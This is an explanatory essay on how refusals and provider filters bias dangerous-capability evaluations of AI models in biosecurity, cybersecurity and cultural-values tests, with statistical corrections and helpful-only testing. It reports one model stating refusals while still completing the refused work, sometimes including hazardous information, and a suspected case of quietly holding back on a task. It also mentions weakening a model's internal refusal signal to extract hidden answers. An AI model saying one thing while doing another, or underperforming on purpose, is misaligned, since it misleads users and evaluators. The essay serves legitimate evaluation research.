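GPT-5.5 could serve as the baseline because it answered nearly every question. Suppose it scored 80% on the pathogen questions that Opus 4 answered. Those questions would be easier than the rest, and Opus 4 would need to score more than 80% on them, not just more than 64.7%, to count as better than GPT-5.5.

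The set of questions a model answers can also change while the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a provider filter. Corrected scores from before and after such a change are averages over different questions.

### Agents that refuse half their runs

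SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 as an agent, with software tools and tasks that took many steps. One of these tests, ABC-Bench, has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that DNA suppliers' checks miss them, and programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio reported these results both with refusals scored as zeros and with refusals excluded.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, published scores for eight other models with refused runs excluded, and listed the refusal rates separately. Together these give worst-case bounds. The scores are averages of partial credit, and the bounds work in the same way because every refused run would have scored between 0 and 1. For the fragment-design task:

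| Model | Refused | Refusals excluded | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 42–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 91% | 66–94% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 71% | 34–86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 70% | 35–85% |

Claude Opus 4.6 may not belong in first place, because its perfect score covers only 42% of its runs. The bounds put Claude Sonnet 4 above Sonnet 4.6, however Sonnet 4.6 would have done in the runs it refused. This is strange, because Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% on the robot task and Sonnet 4 scored only 51%, and neither model refused that task. Sonnet 4.6 may have held back in some of the fragment-design runs it didn't openly refuse, in which case its upper bound of 85% is too low.

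On the screening task, three of the eight models refused every run and Claude Opus 4 refused 90%. The paper nevertheless states that all tested agents outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. For the screening task, its data support this for the other four models.

### Refusals that contain answers

GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its runs on the screening task, but SecureBio found that it typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those runs. Many of these runs therefore differ from the refused runs discussed so far, whose outcomes nobody saw.

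The pattern was clearer on ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent plans and carries out a protein redesign using specialised AI tools. GPT-5.5 refused often on most of them, but it frequently declined a request, offered a safer alternative, and then did work that also met the original request. When asked to recommend a design tool, it said it couldn't, then named several correct answers. It sometimes said it would not prepare a structure file and then prepared it anyway. Every run of the planning task contained a refusal, but the runs still earned points.

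If refused runs really produced nothing, the average score could never exceed the share of runs without a refusal. On at least three of the nine tasks it did. Let A be the average score when graders mark every run as it stands. The runs without a refusal can contribute at most 1 − r, so the runs with one must have contributed at least

$$A - (1 - r)$$

This affects the methods for hidden outcomes. Suppose an agent states a refusal in 16 of 20 runs, but six of those 16 also contain a full solution. The agent also solves three of the four runs without a refusal.

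| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Counted as zeros | 15% |
| Excluded | 75% |
| Marked as they stand | 45% |
| Worst-case bounds, treated as unseen | 15–95% |
| Worst-case bounds, marked as they stand | 45–95% |

Marking the refusals triples the lower bound without any new assumption about willingness. In general, if refused runs earn an average score of g, the bounds become

$$s + g\,r \;\le\; c \;\le\; s + r$$

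and their width shrinks from r to r(1 − g). Reweighting and Heckman's correction make no use of this information, because they treat every refused outcome as missing. So does SecureBio's own corrected score on ABLE, which leaves out any run with a refusal statement, even one that went on to earn points. On the planning task, that leaves nothing to average.

A refusal that contains half a solution is not missing data but a censored value in the strict sense, since the model can do at least that much. A statistical model can use this by letting each answered run contribute the probability of its exact score y, and each refused run the probability of scoring at least the z it earned:

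$$L = \prod_{\text{answered}} P(Y = y_i)\prod_{\text{refused}} P(Y \ge z_i)$$

A complete refusal has z = 0 and contributes a factor of 1, so it carries no information. This version still assumes that refusing is unrelated to ability among comparable tasks.

The lower bound is also only as reliable as the marking scheme. A rubric may award points for general steps that belong to any protein-design project, and a harmless alternative plan would earn those points too. However, in about 22 hours of open-ended conversation, three biologists from SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's redirected answers occasionally contained information with dangerous uses.

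Refusals like these can also distort safety tests. A grader such as StrongREJECT, which gives every refusal a zero, would score a run as fully safe even though the user received a working solution.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Liu and colleagues counted a run as refused if the provider's interface returned a refusal error, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted a partial answer or none. Errors are easy to count, but a language model had to identify the second kind of refusal from the transcripts, and its mistakes can push the corrected score either way. If it mistakes an ordinary failure for a refusal because the agent mentioned safety, that failure drops out of the average and the score rises. If it misses a refusal, the run still counts as a failure and the score falls.

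Such mistakes matter most when a model answers few questions. Suppose a model appears to refuse 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, for a corrected score of 70%. If two of the 90 were failed attempts rather than refusals, the corrected score should be seven out of twelve, or 58%. An error of that size could move a model from above GPT-5.5 to below it on the pathogen test.

The choice of rule also affects which runs count toward the average. If an agent states a refusal and then completes the whole task, its run is excluded on ABLE but would be kept under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the agent did not submit a partial answer.

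Testers can limit how much refusals distort results by publishing the count of each outcome. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a test of agents that analyse pathogen genomes, classifies each run as correct, incorrect or refused and reports all three counts. Its pass rate excludes refusals, but readers can use the counts to recalculate it with refusals treated differently. A fourth category could count refusals that earn points, which SecureBio saw on ABLE.

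### What changed later in 2026

SecureBio kept excluding refusals but began to rely less on this correction. The *ABC-Bench* paper, published in June, marks scores as low-confidence when a model refused at least half its runs. For its next assessment, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, its name for a helpful-only model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the version intended for release refused a screening-evasion task outright, while the railfree version set a new record on it. Excluding refusals would have left the release version with no score on that task. SecureBio now lists requesting versions without filters or safety training as a standard practice. It also plans to extend BioTIER, its test of refusals, to assess the quality of responses, which might catch refusals that contain answers.

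The later assessment also raised GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio, from 53.2% in April to 59.7%, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. Refusals alone can't explain the increase. Even if the April score had counted refusals as zeros and GPT-5.5 would have got all of those questions right, it would have reached only 58.1%. A change in the model or the test set-up is more likely, since the April versions differed slightly from the released one and SecureBio had planned to repeat its tests. The new score moves GPT-5.5 above the corrected scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

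OpenAI corrects its own biology tests differently. It counts refusals as successes and calls the result "refusal-adjusted", which sounds like SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" but is the upper worst-case bound. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives both extremes for four tests, along with the score at which each test signals concern. The scores with refusals excluded follow from those two figures:

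| Test | Concern threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals excluded | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

On three of the four tests, refusals don't affect the verdict. Astra is above the threshold for virology and unpublished protocols even if every refusal counts as wrong, and below the threshold for published protocols even if every refusal counts as right. Only on the test of unwritten knowledge does the verdict depend on how refusals are scored. Astra refused the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions on that test, and would have to get ten of those 16 right to reach the threshold.

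Comparing scores adjusted for refusals with unadjusted ones can create a false trend. A chart in the GPT-5.6 card shows GPT-5.4 at 65% on the same test, without adjusting for refusals. The best of the new models, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 84.1% with refusals counted as successes, which looks like a 19-point improvement. But GPT-5.4 scored 83.8% when its refusals were also counted as successes.

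## Twelve commercial models over 41 months of releases

SecureBio's results cover a few models tested at about the same time. To follow capability over a longer period, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, ran the same tests on twelve commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. The models come from four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, and Moonshot AI's Kimi. The trend is by release date, which is partly confounded with model size because Claude 3 Haiku comes from a lighter tier than the later Claude Opus models.

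### Knowledge, resistance and severity

The knowledge test consists of 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. In the resistance test, a language model plays an attacker in 298 scenarios and presses for dangerous help over five rounds, adapting to each reply. GPT-4o-mini grades each conversation from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model resisted throughout. In the severity test, the models answer 200 open-ended technical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scores how complete and usable each answer is. The severity average leaves out refusals and empty replies.

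| Model | Released | All questions right | Hazard questions right | Resistance | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 55.6% | 53.6% | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 68.1% | 69.4% | 66.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 82.0% | 78.6% | 94.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 84.0% | 78.0% | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 67.5% | 60.2% | 76.2 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 77.0% | 73.7% | 89.9 | 73.9 |
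| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 78.1% | 74.0% | 99.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 78.5% | 73.7% | 99.6 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Dec 2024 | 76.9% | 72.0% | 60.2 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 78.6% | 74.7% | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Aug 2026 | 79.6% | 79.3% | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 82.2% | 75.7% | 95.8 | 70.9 |

Overall knowledge rose with every release in the three families that have more than one model. Resistance diverged, with GPT and Claude models ending near the top of the scale while no DeepSeek model reached 75. The newest model in each family gave more severe answers than the oldest, although GPT-5.5's were milder than GPT-5.4's.

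Missing answers are unlikely to explain the rise in severity within the Claude family. Claude Opus 4.8 left 18% of the requests unanswered and averaged 78 on the rest. Its severity would fall to the highest level possible for Claude 3 Haiku only if it averaged below about 35 on the unanswered requests.

The rise in knowledge is less clear on the 304 questions that deal specifically with hazards. The three Claude Opus models all scored about 74%, and GPT-5.5 scored no higher than GPT-5.4. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so small changes would be hard to detect.

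### From right and wrong answers to ability

Jin and colleagues estimated each model's ability with item response theory, which gives more credit for consistent success on hard questions than a plain percentage does. They added a floor of 0.25 for guessing to the usual curve for ability θ and difficulty b, so the chance of a right answer is

$$P = 0.25 + 0.75\,\sigma(\theta - b)$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets the question right 62.5% of the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 80%, and one less lowers it to 45%.

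The difficulty of a question comes from p, the share of the twelve models that got it right:

$$b = \ln\frac{1-p}{p-0.25}$$

A question that ten models got right has a difficulty of −1.25, and one that five got right has a difficulty of +1.25. For each model, a computer searches for the θ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

The standard error of θ depends on how much each question reveals:

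$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i}}, \qquad I_i = \frac{(P_i-0.25)^2(1-P_i)}{0.75^2\,P_i}$$

A question that matches the model's ability adds 0.15 to the sum. One the model gets right 98% of the time adds only 0.02, because a right answer was almost certain.

The standard errors in this study range from 0.09 to 0.16. GPT-5.5's ability in chemistry is 0.40 above GPT-5.4's, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the improvement is probably real. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lead of 0.08 over V4-Flash in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

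Two drops within the Claude family are much too large to be due to chance. Ability in chemistry fell by 0.67 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, and ability in biology fell by 1.14 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. Neither drop shows in the overall percentages, because the other subject improved each time.

### Blocked questions marked wrong

A lower biology score doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge. Jin and colleagues gave zero for wrong, empty and unreadable replies alike, and their statistical model has no second trait to account for unanswered questions. If a provider's filter blocks a question, the estimate of θ falls, and the standard error doesn't reflect the blocking.

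Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right and Opus 4.5 got 84.7%. If both models knew the same amount of biology, a filter would have had to block about 7% of Opus 4.8's questions, or roughly 140, to produce the gap. Few of the biology questions are about hazards, so the filter would have had to block ordinary biology questions too.

Results on medical tests make this unlikely for Opus 4.8 but show that it can happen. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately on several medical tests. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on any of the four text-only tests. Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions on MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on the US medical licensing exam, and 20% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts.

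Fable 5 came last of the four models on MedQA, at 79.7%, when refusals were counted as wrong, but first, at 96.6%, when they were excluded. Its worst-case bounds run from 79.7% to 97.2%, a range that includes GPT-5's 96.0%, so they don't show which model knows more. Still, the refused questions were not especially hard, since all three other models got at least 179 of the same 222 questions right. Basic science made up 92% of Fable 5's refusals but only 45% of the questions it answered.

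### Knowledge as a stand-in for refused capability

When filters don't interfere, a multiple-choice test can measure what a model knows about a topic it won't discuss, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* showed on WMDP. Almost no answers are missing, so the worst-case bounds are narrow.

However, recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. The severity test offers a partial check, because the same twelve models wrote their own answers in it. Kimi K3 had the second-highest knowledge score but gave some of the mildest answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave the most severe answers but had a middling knowledge score. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between knowledge and severity was 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.85. The interval includes both no relationship and a strong one, so the study can't show whether knowledge predicts what a model can write.

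The questions are also less closely related to dangerous work than the phrase "hazardous knowledge" suggests, since more than nine in ten are general science. Of the 304 on hazards, 245 concern chemical safety or toxicology, three concern making pathogens more dangerous, and two concern chemical warfare agents. Rising scores are good evidence that newer models know more science, which an attacker would need, but weak evidence about the most dangerous steps.

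Some of the rise may come from contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. One of the three sources of questions, SciKnowEval, appeared in June 2024, after the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o. Those three models scored between 56% and 68%, and the nine later ones all scored at least 77%. Real progress could produce the same gap, and Jin and colleagues did not test for contamination. In a smaller trial on cybersecurity, even GPT-3.5 Turbo got 98.7% of 75 public questions right. The researchers suspect that the models had seen those questions in training. Whatever the reason, such a high score from a 2023 model leaves little room to measure later progress.

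### Silence scored as resistance

In the resistance test, the three Claude Opus models returned empty replies in 68–79% of the rounds, compared with 15% for GPT-5.4, 28% for GPT-5.5, and 0% to 2.3% for the other models. Jin and colleagues attribute the empty replies to provider filters, but the replies came without an error message to confirm this.

The grader gave empty replies nearly full marks for resistance, so a resistance score combines the model's behaviour with the filter's. The rank correlation between a model's share of empty replies and its resistance score was 0.935. SecureBio's BioTIER likewise counts blocked and empty replies as refusals, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

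| Model | Empty replies | Resistance | Resistance in scenarios without empty replies | Resistance if wholly silent scenarios score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 89.9 | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 99.6 | 98.8 | 28.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 99.6 | 98.5 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 96.3 | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.3% | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

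Claude Opus 4 earned 63 of its 90 points in scenarios where it never produced a visible reply. In the 76 scenarios without any empty replies, it scored 69, lower than Claude 3 Haiku's score of 76. The apparent improvement from Haiku to Opus 4 may therefore be due to a filter. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 still scored nearly 99 in scenarios without empty replies, so these models seem to resist by themselves, at least in the scenarios the filter didn't affect (37 for Opus 4.5 and 57 for Opus 4.8).

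The filter can't account for the whole correlation, which is still about 0.81 when recalculated with only the scenarios that had no empty replies. A likely reason is that companies that filter heavily also train their models to refuse.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 have almost identical average abilities on the knowledge test, but their resistance differs by 30 points. The gap shrinks to nine points in scenarios without empty replies, so most of it may come from filtering software around the model rather than from the model's alignment training.

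### Blocks that come before the model's reasoning

A provider filter and a model's own refusals hide outcomes one after the other. If the filter blocks a share f of requests and the model refuses a share m of those that reach it, the total refusal rate is

$$r = f + (1-f)\,m$$

*BioSecBench-Refusal* measured the two parts separately by looking for each provider's refusal codes or standard messages. It gave 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard to 16 combinations of model and agent software, three times each. Most refusals came from filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. On the routine tasks, filters blocked GPT-5.5 40% of the time and the model itself refused another 4%. Since only 60% of the attempts reached the model, m is 4/60, or about 7%. Without the filter, GPT-5.5's refusal rate could be from 4% to 44%, depending on how many of the blocked tasks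 it would have refused.

Refusals by a filter that reads only the request are in one way easier to correct for than a model's own refusals. Such a filter doesn't see the model's answer, so among tasks with the same wording, its blocking can't depend on whether the model would have succeeded. But it may block every attempt at a given wording, leaving no answers to reweight. A filter that also reads answers is worse, because it may remove the good ones. Okonkwo and colleagues found signs of both kinds of filter. On a test of specialist medicine, 266 of Claude Fable 5's 305 refusals were empty, but the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the provider had blocked.

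Refusal rates also depend heavily on the provider. Weidener and colleagues found that 19 models given the same protein-design requests refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. After adjustment for task and risk, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 78. At that ratio, if a typical model from another provider refused 10% of a set of requests, a comparable Anthropic model would refuse 70%.

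Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched attempts. Such close agreement is hard to explain if the refusals came from each model's own weights, so it supports the view that the access route caused them. The researchers did not test this directly by sending the same model through several routes.

Filters can distort a trend if providers make them stricter for newer models. On the harmless protein requests, refusals rose from 33% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions inside stories, found a larger jump. Filters blocked Claude Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was not affected. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 attempts that got through, some of which were among the hardest in the set. Counting blocks as failures would make the newer model appear to have lost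 nearly all its ability.

### Whether refusals or severity drive expected harm

Jin and colleagues combine refusals and severity into one measure, expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{severity}$$

Across the twelve models, expected harm had a rank correlation of −0.92 with the refusal rate, which includes empty replies, and only −0.16 with severity. On these figures, differences in harm come almost entirely from how often a service refuses, which seems to support the claim that alignment, not capability, drives risk.

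Counting only the refusals that the models wrote themselves changes the result. Claude Opus 4.8 withheld 18% of its answers, but empty replies accounted for 17 of those 18 percentage points. If those empty replies had been answers as severe as the visible ones, its expected harm would rise from 63.9, the third-lowest of the twelve, to 77.2, the highest. Recalculating from the published tables on this basis weakens the correlation with refusals to −0.55 and changes the correlation with severity to +0.69.

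Refusals explain most of the differences between these services as customers use them, but severity matters at least as much once the effect of the filters is removed. The second result is tentative because, with twelve models, a correlation needs to be about 0.57 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance, and because nobody knows how severe the blocked answers would have been.

### Generous automatic grades

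Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently graded 50 conversations from the resistance test and 50 answers from the severity test. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 24 points higher than theirs for resistance and 18 points higher for severity. But it ranked the items in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for severity.

The grader's errors vary, so they can distort the trends in a way that a constant error would not. For resistance, the grader inflated scores most for conversations that the experts judged unsafe. Weak models' scores were therefore probably inflated more than strong models' scores, and the real gap between DeepSeek and the other families may be wider than the measured one. For severity, the grader mostly exaggerated the danger of mild answers, which pushes scores together at the top of the scale. It also scored GPT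 models' answers about 8 points above the average of five other automatic graders, compared with 1 to 3 points above for the other families. This difference affects comparisons between families more than the trend within one.

Jin and colleagues also converted the severity scores to the experts' scale. On that scale, all twelve models score between 51.5 and 56.1. Severity therefore rose by less than five points in 26 months even in the Claude family, which had both the lowest and the highest original scores.

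## Testing versions of a model that were not trained to refuse

Outsiders can only estimate what a model would have done with a request that it refused. For example, when researchers reworded requests for toxin-like proteins, GPT-5 refused less, but the new wording may also have changed the task. A developer can instead keep the requests the same and test a different version of the model. This can be a helpful-only version, which carries out harmful requests like any others, or snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The tester then sees the outcomes that refusals would have hidden, and no longer has to guess which tasks the released model refuses. The tester still has to assume that the tested version is as capable as the released one.

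### The best score of any snapshot

According to the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of the model, several with broad safety training, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic considered every snapshot's scores in its assessment, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

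Taking the highest score guards against relying on a snapshot that still refuses or that has lost ability. But the highest of several scores also tends to be a lucky one. If K snapshots have the same ability c, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of σ, the expected best score is

$$E[\text{best}] \approx c + d_K\,\sigma, \qquad d_2 = 0.56,\quad d_6 = 1.27$$

On a test of 50 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation σ is about 7 points. The best of two snapshots would score 54% on average, and the best of six would score 59%. A developer that tested two snapshots of one model and six of the next would therefore see an average rise of five points even if ability had not changed. The real effect is probably smaller, because all snapshots take the same tasks and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Overestimating ability is safer than underestimating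 it when deciding on safeguards, but it can distort a trend across models.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If both versions took the same test, the difference in their scores would directly measure how much capability Fable's extra safeguards hide.

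Anthropic published such a difference for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. A test of real hacking or dangerous biology would probably show a larger gap.

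Even a small gap can conceal a lot of filtering, because Fable's safeguards can pass a request to a weaker backup model instead of blocking it. Let f be the share of tasks that go to the backup, $c_M$ the main model's success rate on those tasks, and $c_B$ the backup's. Then

$$\text{gap} = f\,(c_M - c_B)$$

If Fable would solve 80% of these tasks and the backup model 60%, a gap of 5.1 points means about a quarter of all tasks went to the backup. If the safeguards had blocked tasks instead of sending them to the backup, the same gap would mean they had affected only about 6%. A tester who doesn't notice the switch also credits Fable with the backup's successes. Fable's score is then a lower bound on its ability only if Fable could have solved those tasks too.

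Anthropic used Mythos 5.2 for its biology trial of the newer pair. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were. These results show what people can do with the model under looser safeguards, but not how much of that help Fable withholds.

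Mythos is not a helpful-only model either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and used a separate helpful-only version to test how well the model could run influence campaigns. Comparing Fable with Mythos therefore measures the effect of the extra safeguards, but not the effect of the refusals both learned in training.

### A hardened network with the safeguards off

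The clearest recent evidence of rising capability comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute designed its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, as a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It tested three models on the range with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

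GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). That outcome is missing at random, so excluding the run does not bias the score. Counting it as a failure would lower the score only to 92%. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 runs starts at 76%, so chance can't explain the difference from Sol's score of zero.

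Until April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute estimated that its 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

Testing with the safeguards on might have reversed the trend. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping, while Sol refuses 59%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Multiplying each success rate by the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse gives 11% for Sol and 5% for Astra. The refusal and success rates come from different tests, so these results are only an illustration, but they show how refusals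 could make a model that is about twice as capable appear about half as capable.

A perfect score on Zero Energy, even without refusals, doesn't predict success in real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the error makes all the scores too high but doesn't explain why Astra did better. Sol's zero could also understate its ability, because it might have got further with better software tools.

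With the safeguards disabled, Astra broke in and Sol didn't, most likely because Astra is more capable. These results don't fit the claim that alignment, not capability, drives risk. Because the comparison follows release dates, it can't show whether the improvement came from a larger model, better training or both.

### Publishing results from before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies should publish two sets of results for each model: what it can do before the company adds safeguards, and how reliably it refuses afterwards. Companies should also test how easily someone could get around the safeguards.

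*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that few companies published test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so in detail for o1, but when it rated o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool, a "medium" risk, it promised the detailed results for later. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused, and published no results for the finished models. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, although it let customers retrain the model in ways that could remove them. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused.

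Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in one test, the fully trained model refused and the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. These results suggest that the model couldn't run such a campaign even if its refusals failed.

Bowen and colleagues answer the objection that a single good argument should be enough. They say a model's refusals are worth testing even if it can't do anything dangerous, because the same safeguards may have to protect a later, more capable model. If a model refuses reliably, the company still needs to know what would happen if someone got around the refusals.

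Security is a more serious worry. A company may have to create a helpful-only version just for these tests, and a thief could use it without removing any refusals. Bowen and colleagues think that strong security and restricted access can deal with this. Their answer is reasonable for a company that already guards the weights of its released model, since a thief who stole those could retrain the model to stop refusing. It is weaker when outside testers have access, because each tester is another possible source of a leak.

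Outsiders can't check a company's results from before it added safeguards unless they have access to those versions of the model. Bowen and colleagues want companies to let government agencies test these versions under strict confidentiality. The agencies would see the detailed results and publish summaries, and the public would learn at least whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gave the proposal some support by requiring companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

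The proposal doesn't address cost. Companies often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have no earlier version to test and would have to train a separate one. They would also have to run many tests twice. The second run may be cheap for automated tests. Thesis9, for example, puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy at about $50. Trials with human participants are much harder to repeat. A company could reasonably run those only on the version without safeguards, and use cheaper tests to measure refusals.

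### Refusals that rose while accuracy held

Comparing snapshots can also show whether refusal training destroys knowledge or only hides it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) did this for cultural values in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance. The researchers found that training stopped models from giving accurate answers they had, an effect they call the "alignment veto".

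The accuracy of an answer depends on how far it is from the national average:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{model's answer} - \text{survey average}|}{\text{length of the answer scale}}$$

For OLMo-3-32B, an open model, the researchers could test versions from three successive stages of training. The first uses example answers, the second uses preferences between answers, and the third uses tasks whose results a computer can check. These are the results for the 29 sensitive questions, with worst-case bounds for accuracy on all of them:

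| Training stage | Refused | Accuracy when it answered | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Preferred answers | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Checkable tasks | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43–0.79 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, but accuracy on the questions the model answered rose and then held steady. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training filtered the model's output without damaging its knowledge.

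Another possibility is that the model increasingly refused the questions it was bad at, so its accuracy on the rest held steady while its knowledge declined. The bounds overlap, so they can't rule this out.

Selection alone probably can't explain the first step. Suppose that training changed none of the model's answers, and that the model kept refusing every question it had refused before. Let x be its accuracy on the questions it newly refused at the second stage. Then

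$$0.907 \times 0.599 = 0.814 \times 0.670 + 0.093\,x$$

This gives x ≈ −0.02, which is impossible because accuracy can't be negative. Either the answers improved or the model began answering some questions it had previously refused.

From the second stage to the third, the same calculation gives x ≈ 0.68. That is close to the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered, so the result fits a model whose knowledge stayed the same and whose new refusals fell more or less at random. It also fits a model that lost some knowledge and hid the loss by refusing selectively. If m is the final version's accuracy on the questions it refused, its accuracy on all of them is

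$$0.643 \times 0.667 + 0.357\,m$$

A model that always picked the middle of the scale would score at least 0.5 on any question, so m = 0.5 is a pessimistic guess, and it gives an overall accuracy of 0.61. If the second version would have scored 0.67 on all the questions, selection could have hidden a loss of about six points, but probably not much more.

For the refused questions, Zahraei and colleagues also read the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers as it began to refuse, and calculated the average answer these implied. Across all the models, these hidden answers had an accuracy of 0.718 on the sensitive questions, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. The hidden answers should have been less accurate if the models had mainly refused questions they couldn't answer correctly.

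The 0.028 lead is less convincing than the absence of a deficit. A weighted average of several answers tends to be closer to a national average than any single answer, which could give the hidden answers an advantage. However, the same advantage should exist on moderately sensitive questions, and the lead didn't appear there. The lead also disappeared on a broader set of 222 questions that other language models had rated as sensitive. In a separate experiment, the researchers weakened a model's internal refusal signal, and the model then wrote out the answer with the highest hidden probability.

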